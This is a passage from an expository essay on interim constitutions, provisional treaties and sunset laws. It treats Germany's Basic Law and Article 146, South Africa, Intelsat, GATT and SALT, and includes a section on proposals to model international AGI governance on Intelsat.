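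The East German government was in more of a hurry. Wolfgang Schäuble, the West German interior minister, later wrote that the East German premier, Lothar de Maizière, visited Kohl at his holiday retreat in Austria that summer, tormented by the fear that his country's economy could collapse any day. He wanted to bring accession forward to 14 October. In the early hours of 23 August, the People's Chamber voted 294 to 62 for accession, effective 3 October.

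### What the Unification Treaty changed

The two governments signed the Unification Treaty on 31 August, eight days after the People's Chamber had set the date for joining. The eastern negotiators had little left to bargain with. The treaty extended West German law to the east, with a list of exceptions. According to the federal interior ministry's page *Constitution of the Federal Republic of Germany*, both parliaments approved the choice of Article 23 with two-thirds majorities. Neither state held a referendum. According to Mangold, the treaty was too complex for people without legal training to follow.

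Article 4 of the treaty amended the Basic Law in six places. The new preamble stated that the Germans had completed their unity and that the Basic Law applied to the whole people, and it dropped the phrase "for a transitional period". The treaty also repealed Article 23. Kommers explains that this fixed Germany's borders, since territory lost in the Second World War could no longer accede.

The negotiators kept Article 146 but added a clause applying the Basic Law to the entire German people "since the achievement of the unity and freedom of Germany". This removed the provisional label, but the Basic Law still ceases to apply on the day a constitution freely adopted by the people takes effect. In 1949 the article could be read as a promise tied to reunification. The new wording treats reunification as already accomplished, so no future event remains that could prompt anyone to use the article.

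People who still wanted a new constitution got Article 5 of the Unification Treaty, in which the two governments recommended that the legislature of united Germany deal within two years with constitutional questions that unity had raised. It named four topics: relations between the federation and the states, a possible merger of Berlin and Brandenburg, the addition of state objectives (goals such as environmental protection that bind the state but give individuals no right to sue), and "the question" of applying Article 146, including a referendum. Berlit calls this weak review clause a formula compromise, since it fixed neither the form nor the procedure of the debate. That favoured the Christian Democrats, who wanted no new constitution and would get their way if nothing happened.

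### The joint commission

The parties argued for most of 1991 over who should carry out the review. The Social Democrats proposed a constitutional council of 120 members, half of them women. The assembly that elects the federal president would choose the members by a qualified majority, and they could come from outside parliament. Alliance 90 and the Greens wanted 160 members, half elected by the Bundestag and half by the state parliaments. The governing Christian Democrats and liberals asked for a committee of 32 sitting politicians. The parties settled on a commission of 64 with no outside members, half from the Bundestag and half from the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments.

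The commission needed a two-thirds majority, or 43 votes, to make a recommendation, the same proportion that an amendment needs in parliament. Neither large party could reach 43 votes without the other, even with the support of all the small parties. Either could therefore block any change and leave the Basic Law as it stood.

The two-year limit was not binding either. Counted from unification, it would have ended in October 1992. The Bundestag's *Bericht der Gemeinsamen Verfassungskommission* (1993), the commission's final report, records an understanding that the two years began only when the commission first met, in January 1992. The commission missed its deadline of 31 March 1993 and extended it to the autumn. Nobody objected, because the founding resolutions had said only that the report "should" arrive by the March date.

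The commission received about 800,000 submissions from the public, many of them pre-printed postcards and signature lists. Direct democracy drew the most, with more than 266,000. The members examined almost half the articles of the Basic Law in 26 sessions and nine hearings. The votes most closely related to popular authorship are listed below. Each proposal needed 43 votes.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
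|---|---|---|---|
| Let citizens place a matter before the Bundestag | 29 | 27 | 0 |
| Let citizens force a referendum on a federal law | 28 | 27 | 0 |
| Hold a referendum on a constitutional amendment if a quarter of the Bundestag asks for one | 23 | 29 | 1 |
| Add the completion of Germany's "inner unity" to the preamble | 38 | 22 | 0 |
| Replace the Basic Law, or put it to a popular vote, under Article 146 | no motion | | |

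Kommers lists a referendum on the Basic Law among the proposals that the commission rejected, and thinks it was perhaps the most popular of them. The commission's report shows that members never voted on that proposal. They discussed Article 146 in a single session, on 22 April 1993. They planned a second debate but did not hold it, and nobody moved to use the article or to delete it.

In that session most speakers denied that the Basic Law lacked legitimacy. They argued that the state parliaments had adopted it in 1949, that the freely elected People's Chamber had chosen to join it, and that neither the American constitution of 1787 nor the Weimar constitution had gone to a popular vote. They also took Article 146 to be merely declaratory, a reminder that a people can always make a new constitution. Parliament had rewritten the article in 1990 by an ordinary amendment, they reasoned, and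 an amending parliament, bound by Article 79(3), could not authorise anyone to abolish the Basic Law. One member disagreed, maintaining that the article was still a promise of a new constitution or a general revision. Others said a popular vote could help bring east and west together.

The commission's members dropped the question of a referendum "at the present time" for practical reasons. They reasoned that a referendum could only be about the amendments. The most important of these, on European integration, was already in force, because the commission had dealt with it first so that parliament could ratify the Maastricht Treaty. The members doubted that the remaining changes justified a national vote.

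Wolfgang Ullmann of Alliance 90, one of the most committed reformers, had been active in the East German opposition. He left the commission in May 1993 because he saw none of his expectations met, and his group gave up its seat. In October the commission unanimously adopted a report recommending changes to 23 articles. Eight of these concerned Europe, including a new Article 23 on the European Union, which took over the number of the old accession article. The others included duties on the state to promote equality between women and men in practice and to protect the natural foundations of life.

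In January 1994 the three main party groups put the remaining fifteen articles into a joint bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes* (1994). Article 146 was not among them. Alliance 90 and the Greens introduced a bill for a new constitution. The former communists proposed that both houses adopt a draft by simple majority and submit it to a referendum. They argued, in a text printed by the Bundestag, that the Basic Law had been valid only for the period of Germany's division. Parliament adopted most of the joint bill that year, and the rival bills failed.

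### Article 146 since 1994

The Constitutional Court gave Article 146, the replacement clause, a new use in its judgment of 30 June 2009 on the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganised the European Union. The judges accepted the treaty with conditions, but ruled that no majority in parliament could let Germany become a member state of a European federation, because Article 79(3) protects Germany's existence as a sovereign state. Only the German people could take that step, by adopting a new constitution. The court described Article 146 as confirming a right that the people already have before any constitution. It left open whether the principles protected by Article 79(3) would bind the people if they used that right in legal continuity with the Basic Law.

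In this ruling, the court agreed with the commission's majority that Article 146 creates no new right, but it gave the article a practical function. The article, which the drafters wrote to end a provisional text, is now part of the permanent constitution and marks the limit of what German governments may agree to in Brussels.

Arguments over a popular vote on the Basic Law have revived from time to time. Mangold, writing for a symposium on possible Irish unification, describes the German people's power to make a constitution as apparently postponed to another day. She thinks the manner of unification at least contributed to the rise of the far right in the east. That may be so, but mass unemployment and the loss of familiar institutions would probably have followed accession under any constitution, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the manner of unification. Around the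 Basic Law's seventy-fifth anniversary in 2024, Bodo Ramelow of the Left Party, then premier of Thuringia, called for a popular vote on it.

Parliament has continued to amend the Basic Law rather than replace it. In December 2024 it wrote the main features of the Constitutional Court into the text, so that a hostile majority could not remake the court by ordinary statute. In March 2025 the outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment on public borrowing a week before its successor first met. In the new Bundestag the far-right Alternative for Germany and the Left Party together hold more than a third of the seats, so the centre parties can no longer amend the text on their own. If amendment stays blocked, Article 146 may attract more interest, since it sets no required majority for adopting a new constitution, though nobody had begun to use it by late 2026.

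### Weighing the explanations

A replacement clause keeps a text in force when nobody acts. This default explains little about unification in 1990, because East Germany had its own constitution and the Basic Law would have stayed in the west if the East German parliament had done nothing. It explains much more about 1993, when the commission could let the matter drop without a vote and the Basic Law continued. If the Unification Treaty had made the Basic Law expire at the end of 1994 unless the people confirmed it, the same commission would have had to organise a referendum, and the Christian Democrats would have had as much reason as anyone to want one.

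Accession under Article 23 was the easier route because it needed one declaration from one parliament and had already worked for the Saarland. Without Article 23, even politicians in a hurry would have had to amend the Basic Law or negotiate a new text. The article is therefore a large part of the reason the Basic Law spread east within a year. Germans could still have written a new constitution after accession, and Article 5 of the Unification Treaty left room for that.

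There is strong evidence that time pressure mattered in 1990. De Maizière's fears, the emigration and the uncertainty in Moscow were all reasons not to call a constituent assembly, and opponents of the Round Table draft cited the risk of delay. By 1992 Germany was united and fully sovereign, and the commission could take eighteen months over its work. Time pressure can therefore explain why the politicians put off writing a constitution, but not why they never wrote one. The delay still hurt the reformers, because unification had been the occasion for a new constitution, and once it was complete a referendum looked like a formality.

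Proven performance is the only explanation that applies equally to both decisions. The Basic Law already had a good reputation in 1989, and the commission's members agreed across party lines that parliamentary democracy had proved itself. Even the Social Democrats' motion of 1991 proposed developing the Basic Law into a constitution for united Germany rather than starting afresh. But most East Germans had never lived under the Basic Law. When they voted for accession, they may have been choosing the western currency and standard of living as much as the constitution, and neither the polls nor the election can separate those motives.

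West Germany had four times the population and nearly all the money, and the treaty reflects that. East Germany took over western law with some exceptions, while the west accepted a few amendments and a recommendation. This imbalance narrowed easterners' choices and probably explains why Article 5 of the treaty was so weak. But a freely elected eastern parliament chose accession by more than four to one, so the imbalance does not show that the west imposed the Basic Law on an unwilling population.

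The reformers had draft constitutions, but no institution had a duty to adopt one. Besides the Round Table draft, a citizens' initiative published a complete constitution for united Germany in June 1991, and the commission had it on file. The treaty gave the task to the existing legislature, which owed its powers to the Basic Law, and under the commission's voting rule any change needed the agreement of the two large parties. This explanation is partly circular, because the Christian Democrats opposed a constitutional council for the same reason that they opposed a new constitution. Still, a council elected for the purpose would at least have had to vote on a text.

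The Basic Law seems to have been kept for different reasons at different times. In 1990 politicians extended it to the east because this was the easier route and time was short. Afterwards it stayed in force by default, helped by a high voting threshold and the lack of any body required to produce a successor. Its good reputation made both decisions easier, and without it the reformers would probably have found more allies. The order of events also mattered, because politicians settled the urgent questions first and left the constitutional one until little depended on it.

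The German case cannot show how much each cause contributed, because nearly all of them favored keeping the Basic Law. Nobody can observe a Germany that had the same deadline but no Article 23, or the same clauses but a constitution that had worked badly. The circumstances were also unusual, since a rich state absorbed a failing one and the interim text was forty years old and well regarded. Outcomes differed even within Germany, as Thuringia, which joined the Federal Republic at reunification, replaced its own interim statute within a few years.

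## Other provisional constitutions and treaties

The Basic Law's replacement clause has no date. Some other drafters named the people who had to write the successor and gave them a deadline, while others promised a successor but did little to bring it about. The United States and the Soviet Union kept observing an interim treaty for almost nine years after it expired.

### Texts that arranged their own replacement

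South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 was a compromise over who should write the permanent one. The African National Congress expected to win the country's first election open to all races and wanted an elected assembly to write it. The white minority government wanted guarantees before it gave up power. The negotiators therefore wrote an interim constitution themselves and left the permanent one to the new parliament, within limits they set in advance.

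South Africa's interim constitution took effect on 27 April 1994. It gave the two houses of parliament, sitting together as a Constitutional Assembly, two years to adopt a permanent constitution by a two-thirds majority. The new constitution had to comply with 34 principles that the Assembly could not change, and a new Constitutional Court had to certify that it did. *Interim Imposition*, a 2004 essay by the political theorist Andrew Arato published by the Carnegie Council, lists democratic citizenship, federalism, minority rights and special rights for traditional communities among these principles.

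The negotiators also planned for a draft that won only a simple majority. A panel of experts would look for wording that could win two-thirds. If the panel failed, a draft with a simple majority could go to a referendum, where it needed 60%. If voters rejected it, the president had to dissolve parliament and call an election, and the new Assembly would have one more year.

The Assembly adopted its text on 8 May 1996, a day before the deadline. In September the court refused to certify it, partly because it gave the provinces weaker powers than the principles required. The Assembly amended the text within weeks, the court certified it in December, and it took effect on 4 February 1997.

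Neither side had much to gain from delay. The interim constitution made the ANC share its cabinet with smaller parties, and those parties could expect to do no better if the drafting failed and the question went to the voters. Arato singles out this use of power-sharing. Guaranteed cabinet seats reassured the minority during the transition, and the drafters could leave them out of the permanent constitution because the first one was only interim.

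Thuringia, one of the five states that East Germany re-created in 1990, included an expiry date of 31 December 1992 in its provisional state statute. The new state parliament adopted the statute in November 1990 and also had to write the state constitution. The parties had not finished the constitution by late 1992, so parliament relaxed the deadline and the statute stayed in force. Parliament adopted a constitution in October 1993, and voters approved it a year later.

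Thuringia's politicians missed the deadline for a permanent constitution, which they had the power to extend. They did have to vote on the extension, which nobody in Bonn ever had to do for the Basic Law. Thuringia's task was also much easier than South Africa's, because the Basic Law already required every state to be democratic and to respect the rule of law, and the other eastern states had adopted constitutions by mid-1993 that could serve as models.

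Governments used a similar method for satellites. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the bargain. The Americans had the technology and wanted to move quickly. They received 60.1% of the votes, and the rules for admitting new members guaranteed them at least 50.5%. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system. In return the United States promised to renegotiate the terms later, by which time everyone expected its technological lead to have shrunk.

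Article IX of the interim agreement, printed in UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), set a timetable for replacing it. Intelsat's governing committee had to submit a report recommending permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference on the report, and the governments were to aim for a permanent agreement in force by 1 January 1970. The permanent agreement had to serve the aims stated in the interim agreement's preamble, stay open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the investments already made, and let every party contribute to general policy.

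Article XV, a replacement clause like Article 146 of the Basic Law, kept the interim agreement in effect until the permanent one took over. This favoured the Americans, who would keep their majority for as long as the talks continued. Forethought reports that American negotiators had wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible.

The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened the following February. Delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, after three conferences and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. By then two-thirds of the interim parties, holding at least two-thirds of the investment shares, had accepted it (*Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). The new terms capped the American vote at 40%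 and took management away from COMSAT after a transition that lasted until 1979.

The interim agreement required the committee to report and the United States to hold a conference, though it did not require anyone to reach a settlement. The other members could press their case at the conference. They also had some leverage, since any government could withdraw on three months' notice and a global system needed ground stations in many countries.

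### Texts that waited for a successor

Iraq's Revolutionary Command Council, the ruling body of the Ba'ath Party regime, issued an interim constitution in July 1970, the latest of several since the monarchy fell in 1958. It was to remain in force until a permanent constitution replaced it, but it set no date for that. The council could amend it by a two-thirds vote of its own members. Saddam Hussein's government drafted a permanent constitution in 1990 but dropped it after invading Kuwait that August. The interim constitution lasted until the American-led invasion of 2003.

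Better drafting would hardly have helped, because the council controlled the army, the courts and the amendment procedure and could have ignored or removed any deadline. An interim constitution also gave it the institutions of a state while leaving it free to change them.

South Sudan's Transitional Constitution took effect at independence on 9 July 2011 and set out a much more detailed procedure for its replacement. A commission had a year from its appointment to review the text and prepare a draft, which a national conference would debate and the legislature would adopt. Parliament extended the commission's deadline, and civil war broke out in December 2013. The peace agreements of 2015 and 2018 both promised a permanent constitution, and politicians amended the transitional one to fit new power-sharing deals. In September 2024 the parties extended the transition again, to February 2027,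 and postponed the country's first election to December 2026.

South Sudan's procedure named the drafters and set dates, but the country's leaders lost nothing by missing a date. The transitional text stayed in force, and the people who held office under it kept their posts. An election would have threatened their positions, but they could postpone that too.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lasted because its planned successor, the International Trade Organization, was never established. In 1947, 23 countries agreed to cut tariffs while a larger group was negotiating the organization's charter. The GATT was meant to hold the tariff cuts in place until the charter was ready. Governments therefore applied it from 1 January 1948 under a "Protocol of Provisional Application", which exempted their existing laws from many of its rules. Most could join without asking their parliaments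 to ratify a treaty.

Delegates signed the charter of the International Trade Organisation (ITO) in Havana in March 1948, but most governments waited for the United States, and in December 1950 the Truman administration stopped seeking approval from Congress. The GATT had no expiry date and no named successor other than the ITO. Over the next four decades, GATT members held repeated rounds of tariff negotiations, admitted more than a hundred countries and set up procedures for settling disputes. The secretariat in Geneva formally remained the "interim commission" of the ITO, which was never created.

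The World Trade Organization replaced the provisional GATT on 1 January 1995, after 47 years. Its founders kept the GATT's main rules in the new agreement but dropped the protocol that had made them provisional, so the rules became permanent. No clause had obliged the GATT's members to replace it. They did so when they also wanted to regulate services and intellectual property, which the old text did not cover.

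### A disputed label and an ignored expiry date

Article 370 of India's constitution, in force from 1950, limited the Indian parliament's power over the state of Jammu and Kashmir. Its heading included the words "temporary provisions". The president of India could end it by public notice, but only after a recommendation from the state's own constituent assembly. That assembly finished the state constitution in 1956 and dissolved in January 1957 without making that recommendation.

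The Supreme Court of India then had to decide what "temporary" meant for Article 370, since Jammu and Kashmir's constituent assembly, whose recommendation was needed to end the article, no longer existed. In *Prem Nath Kaul* (1959), the court stressed that the arrangement had depended on the assembly's final decision, which suggested that it was meant to last for a limited time. In *Sampat Prakash* (1968), it held that the article had continued after the assembly dissolved because nobody had used the procedure for ending it. The court went further in *State Bank of India v. Santosh Gupta* (2016), holding that the article remained in force despite a heading that called it temporary and could end only on the assembly's recommendation, a reading that made it practically permanent.

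On 5 and 6 August 2019 the Indian government ended the operation of Article 370 of the constitution, which had given Jammu and Kashmir special autonomy. The article called for a recommendation from the state's constituent assembly, which no longer existed, so the government first issued an order that substituted the state's legislature. The national parliament, which was exercising the legislature's powers at the time, then made the recommendation. In December 2023 five Supreme Court judges unanimously upheld the result. They found that the article had been temporary from the start, that the president could still end it after the assembly dissolved, and that the assembly's recommendation had never bound him. They rejected the substitution but held that the president had not needed it.

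The clause therefore supported opposite conclusions once the assembly no longer existed. The article had become permanent if only the assembly could end it, but the president could act alone if the assembly's role was advisory. The drafters had not said what should happen without the assembly, and the heading was little help to the judges.

The Interim Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972 had an expiry date. The agreement, a product of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* gives its term as five years from 3 October 1972, unless a fuller agreement replaced it earlier. In the text reproduced by the National Academies, both sides undertook to continue "active negotiations" on offensive weapons and agreed that the interim obligations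 would not prejudice the terms of the next treaty. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers. Congress approved it but asked that any later treaty give the two countries equal limits, so the short term probably made the unequal numbers easier to accept.

The successor was not ready in 1977. In the months before the expiry date, American officials discussed whether to ask Congress for an extension. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought a debate in Congress undesirable at that point, and that another official warned of the damage if the Soviets refused to extend. The committee decided to do nothing for the time being. In September each government announced that it would take no action inconsistent with the agreement while talks continued, as long as the other did the same.

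The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979, with equal ceilings that included 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, the United States did not ratify the treaty, but both governments observed its limits, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. President Reagan decided in 1982 that the United States would not undercut the expired SALT I agreement or the unratified treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, according to his statement held by the Reagan Library (1986). He ended that policy on 27 May 1986 and gave Soviet violations as the main reason in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian).

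Both sides kept observing the limits after the expiry clause ended their legal duty to do so. Each could watch the other's launchers by satellite and could resume building if it saw cheating, so a political promise had much of the same effect as a treaty. The promise was also easier to drop, because Reagan needed no vote in Congress and did not have to give notice. No treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons took effect until 1994.

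### Intelsat as a model for advanced AI

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that early Intelsat is a useful model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match the best human performers at nearly all economically valuable mental work. They note that Intelsat was a joint project to build a technology with both commercial and strategic value, and that its satellites covered every continent by 1969, five years after its founding. Weighted voting gave the United States primary control, but the most important decisions needed some support from its allies.

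Forethought's paper on Intelsat argues that interim terms were central to reaching agreement quickly. The founders needed only two years to go from an American statute to a signed agreement, partly because they negotiated in a small group and partly because they could postpone their disagreements. The Americans mainly wanted control over early decisions, such as the type of satellite, and gave up later influence in exchange. The paper suggests that the United States might accept the same trade for AGI.

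The paper does not claim that an international AGI project is the right approach, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. It notes that AGI would have greater military importance than satellites, which would make governments more reluctant to share it. Private companies lead AGI development, whereas the American government had funded much of the early satellite work. The United States also depends on allies for AI chips and the machines that make them, which strengthens the allies' position but could slow the talks. The paper leaves membership, voting shares and enforcement for later work.

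Another difficulty is that the leading country's advantage in AI may grow during the interim period. In 1964 all parties expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could accept poor terms and wait. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to make the trade if its dominance in AI grows over time. The allies would also have reason to hesitate, because a promise to renegotiate might be worth little if the leading country had gained a large economic or military advantage in the meantime.

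In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill drafted a treaty that would be "an interim arrangement". The United States would hold 52% of the project's equity. Definitive arrangements would follow within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

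The draft sets a firm deadline, while Intelsat's agreement set only a target date, but it lacks most of the provisions that got the Intelsat talks started. It does not specify who would prepare a proposal or call a conference, what principles the permanent terms should follow, or what happens if the deadline is missed. Amendments would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block them alone. If the permanent terms also needed two-thirds, the country that gained most from the interim terms could keep them in force indefinitely.

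*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes an alternative to a new international organisation. Companies would develop AGI within a framework set by governments, and investors around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and considers it more practical than plans modelled on Intelsat, especially if AGI is close. The 1964 Intelsat agreement took two years, which was quick for a treaty but may be too slow for AI. Bostrom's model has no interim stage to end, but it also lacks a fixed point at which other governments could demand better terms.

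### Where the scholars disagree

Zulueta-Fülscher's survey covers 30 national texts from 1990 onward that claim legal supremacy for a limited period and provide for a later constitution. It therefore excludes Iraq's 1970 constitution, which is too early, and state-level texts like Thuringia's. Those that had ended by 2015 lasted 3.5 years on average. About a third set no deadline, and about a fifth of the deadlines were missed. Nepal's elected assembly had two years to write a constitution and extended its deadline four times before it was dissolved in 2012. A second assembly also missed its deadline and finished in September 2015.

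War seems to explain much of why some texts ended and others stayed in force. Twenty of the 30 came out of armed conflict, as did at least six of the nine still in force in 2015. Zulueta-Fülscher cites the legal scholar Hallie Ludsin on other causes of delay: a rushed process, parties who gain by stalling, and leaders who keep the wider public out of the drafting. Since the survey, the Central African Republic (2016) and Thailand (2017) have adopted final constitutions, while Sudan replaced one interim text with another in 2019.

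The sample also leaves out earlier interim constitutions, which may have been a different kind of text. In *Interim Constitutions in Post-Conflict Settings*, a report on a 2014 workshop that International IDEA helped to organise, Davies gives a total of 89 interim constitutions since 1945. Before 1990, governments used them mainly after coups. If military rulers tended to keep these texts, as Iraq's did, then replacement was less common over the whole period than the 30 recent cases suggest.

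Arato and the International IDEA writers Davies and Zulueta-Fülscher disagree about how detailed an interim constitution should be. Arato thinks it should prevent a provisional government from becoming a dictatorship, give the new order legitimacy, and let a country learn from experience before it fixes its institutions. He thinks only a detailed text lets people learn from a wide enough range of experience. Davies records the worry that a highly detailed interim text may "ossify" and establish a complete system of government with little public participation. Zulueta-Fülscher recommends less detailed texts where fighting continues and the public cannot take part.

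South Africa's experience supports Arato's view, since its interim constitution was long and detailed but was still replaced on schedule. But the survey supports the worry about detail in another form. Zulueta-Fülscher compared 21 interim constitutions with the texts that followed them and found that drafters rarely changed the form of state or the choice between a parliamentary and a presidential system. They were more willing to add institutions, and seven countries went from one chamber of parliament to two.

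Ozan Varol, whose definition of a temporary constitution requires an expiry date, has also written about this persistence. According to a summary by Scholastica, a publishing platform for academic journals, his *Constitutional Stickiness* argues that countries keep most of their old arrangements even after upheaval, because change is difficult and drafters favour what they know. An expiry date can force a country to adopt a new text, but if Varol is right, the drafters will copy much of the old one, which weakens one reason for making a constitution temporary.

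The definitions also imply different views about provisional texts that last. Under the definition Varol gave Albert, a temporary constitution continues only if the country re-enacts it. Zulueta-Fülscher's definition requires no expiry date, so an interim constitution can remain in force because nobody finishes the next one. Arato accepts that an interim text may legitimately become permanent when open attempts to replace it fail repeatedly, as in Hungary after 1989, but he condemns this as an abuse when the text's own rules make failure extremely likely.

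Arato feared that Iraq's interim constitution, the Transitional Administrative Law of March 2004, had such rules. The American-led occupation authority had kept the drafts secret, rushed the law through and appointed the council that adopted it. Once an assembly was elected, most amendments would need the votes of three-quarters of its members and the unanimous approval of a three-person presidency. The permanent constitution would fail if two-thirds of the voters in any three provinces rejected it.

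Iraq's permanent constitution narrowly passed the referendum of 15 October 2005. Rejection by two-thirds of voters in three provinces would have blocked it. Two provinces with Sunni Arab majorities rejected it by more than that margin, but a third voted against it by only about 55%. The constitution replaced the interim law in May 2006, close to schedule. Zulueta-Fülscher still considers the process a failure in an important respect, because its tight deadlines largely shut the Sunni community out of key stages and contributed to the worsening violence. Replacing an interim law on time is therefore a poor measure of success when the losing side had no real part in the talks.

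### Which features go with replacement

| Interim instrument | Deadline | Named drafter | Binding principles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1993 | Two years, with a referendum or election to follow failure | Elected parliament | 34, enforced by a court | Replaced in 1997 |
| Thuringia, 1990 | End of 1992, then loosened | State parliament | The Basic Law's rules for state constitutions | Replaced in 1993 |
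| Intelsat, 1964 | Report by January 1969; 1970 as a target | Committee, then a conference called by the United States | Four | Replaced in 1973 |
| Iraq, 2004 | Vote on a constitution in 2005, with a new election to follow failure | Elected assembly | Few on content, but a veto for three provinces | Replaced in 2006 |
| Iraq, 1970 | None | None | None | Lasted until the 2003 invasion |
| South Sudan, 2011 | Set for the drafters, then extended | Commission, conference and legislature | None enforced by a court | Not replaced |
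| GATT, 1948 | None | Conference already at work on a charter | None | Lasted 47 years, then replaced |
| Article 370, 1950 | None | State assembly, as adviser on ending it | None | Ended in 2019 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Five years | The two governments | None | Lapsed in 1977, observed until 1986 |

All four texts that were replaced within a decade had both a deadline and a named drafter for the replacement. Neither feature was enough alone. The GATT had drafters working on a charter but no deadline, so the American administration could abandon the charter without deciding what should happen to the GATT. South Sudan's text had both features on paper, but the country's leaders could extend the deadlines and stay in office. The Basic Law also fits the pattern, since it had neither feature and was not replaced within a decade.

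The effect of binding principles is harder to assess. They probably helped South Africa's government and Intelsat's investors accept a process whose result they could not control, because they knew in advance what the new text had to protect. Such principles are not essential, since a permanent constitution replaced Iraq's law of 2004, which had no comparable list. South Africa's interim constitution and Iraq's law also set out what would follow if a draft failed, with a new election as the last resort, and both assemblies finished close to schedule.

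Nine cases are not enough to separate the effect of these clauses from the circumstances in which people wrote them. Participants in the workshop that Davies reports pointed out that few countries choose an interim constitution as a deliberate policy, because political circumstances dictate the form. Negotiators who already want a permanent settlement are more likely to agree on dates and drafters, and rulers who prefer the interim arrangement are more likely to leave them out. The cases are also well known because they were clear successes, lasted unusually long or ended up in court, and four of the nine are not national constitutions. Zulueta-Fülscher's larger sample does not settle the point either, because her figures on deadlines do not separate the texts that countries replaced from those that stayed in force.

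## How often laws with expiry dates are renewed

There are far more temporary statutes than interim constitutions, so statutes should give a better idea of whether an end date shortens a rule's life. Lawyers and economists have worked out the theory in some detail, but the data are patchy. Bar‐Siman‐Tov (2018), who published one of the larger empirical studies, noted a "dearth" of research on how legislatures use temporary laws in practice.

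### Who has to act

A law with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters pass a new law by then. Without an expiry date, it continues until its opponents gather the votes to repeal it. This difference matters most where several bodies can each block legislation.

In the United States, a bill normally has to get through committees and floor votes in both houses of Congress and then win the president's signature. Political scientists call these points "vetogates". Suppose the president and the House of Representatives still support a surveillance law but the Senate has turned against it. A permanent law would stay in force because the Senate cannot repeal it alone, but a law due to expire this year would lapse because the Senate can block its renewal by doing nothing.

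Gersen recounts a debate in the First Congress over James Madison's proposal to put an end date on a law on import duties. Some members thought the date unnecessary, since a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal, and Madison's side won.

Gersen distinguishes the political effort supporters need to pass a law (enactment costs) from the effort they need in later years to fend off repeal (maintenance costs). Blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a law, so a temporary law takes its supporters more effort than a permanent one in the year it expires. It takes less in the years just before, because opponents of a three-year law, for example, have little reason to fight for its repeal in the second year when they can block its renewal in the third. This effect is weaker for a ten-year law,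 because its end is so far away that both sides treat it as permanent at first. Gersen concludes that neither form clearly takes less effort overall.

An end date also makes a law easier to pass. According to *Short-to medium-term residual effects* (2013), a chapter in a book on laws that expire, legislatures use end dates to reduce public opposition, get information from lobbyists and leave the political burden of changing the tax code to their successors. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005), a survey of nine countries and the European Union, also found governments adding end dates to win approval for controversial bills, such as those on counter-terrorism.

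### The pull towards renewal

By the time a law reaches its end date, people have arranged their affairs around it. A tax credit for building low-cost housing leads developers to buy land and banks to lend against the expected credit. If the credit lapses, they lose money at once and know why. Far more taxpayers would gain, but each would gain too little to write to a member of parliament about it.

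Money spent on compliance can have a similar effect, even on firms that opposed a rule. A manufacturer that has bought testing equipment to meet a safety standard cannot get the money back if the standard lapses, and new competitors would enter the market without that expense. This effect depends on firms expecting the rule to last. Gersen points out that companies may hold off on costly changes if they think a temporary rule will end, and may rush to claim a temporary benefit before it does. A legislature may then mistakenly renew a tax break because the response looked strong, or drop a safety rule because the response looked weak, when permanent versions would have produced neither response.

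Agencies and industries that depend on a rule are usually better organised than its critics. Wegrich and colleagues call them "anti-termination coalitions". They may include the agency that enforces the rule, the ministry behind it and the interest groups it serves, and together they know the subject better than anyone else. They know from the expiry date when to mobilise. The officials responsible for cutting regulation have no equally strong natural allies.

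Evaluations tend to help the same side. Wegrich and colleagues found that evaluations mostly measure whether a rule achieves its own goal, such as protecting nature or preventing accidents at work, with much less attention to compliance costs. Legislators may not see the results. The Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle, Switzerland's federal audit office, found that about 80% of the reports written under evaluation clauses were mainly for the executive and only 7% reached parliament.

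Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an arrangement because it already exists, adds to the pressure. An expiring law ends if nobody acts, but the people living under it experience its lapse as a change. A legislator who votes against renewal can also expect blame for whatever goes wrong afterwards. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, suggest that governments can use temporary laws as a "nudge", since a short period under a new rule may change what people want. Their main case is a smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois. They also note that people have to adapt twice if the law lapses, and that legislators may draft a temporary law less carefully.

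When a law burdens a well-organised group, the expiry date is that group's best opportunity to end the law. Gersen cites press accounts that attribute the end of the American assault weapons ban in 2004 to lobbying by the National Rifle Association and to election-year politics. He also notes that the early American riot acts, which gave the authorities powers to break up crowds, were all temporary except Connecticut's, and that legislatures let the temporary ones expire after one to three years.

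### A simple model

Suppose a law runs for terms of T years, and the legislature renews it at the end of each term with probability r. The law is certain to have a first term, reaches a second with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on. The expected number of terms is therefore 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), and the expected life of the law is T/(1 − r) years.
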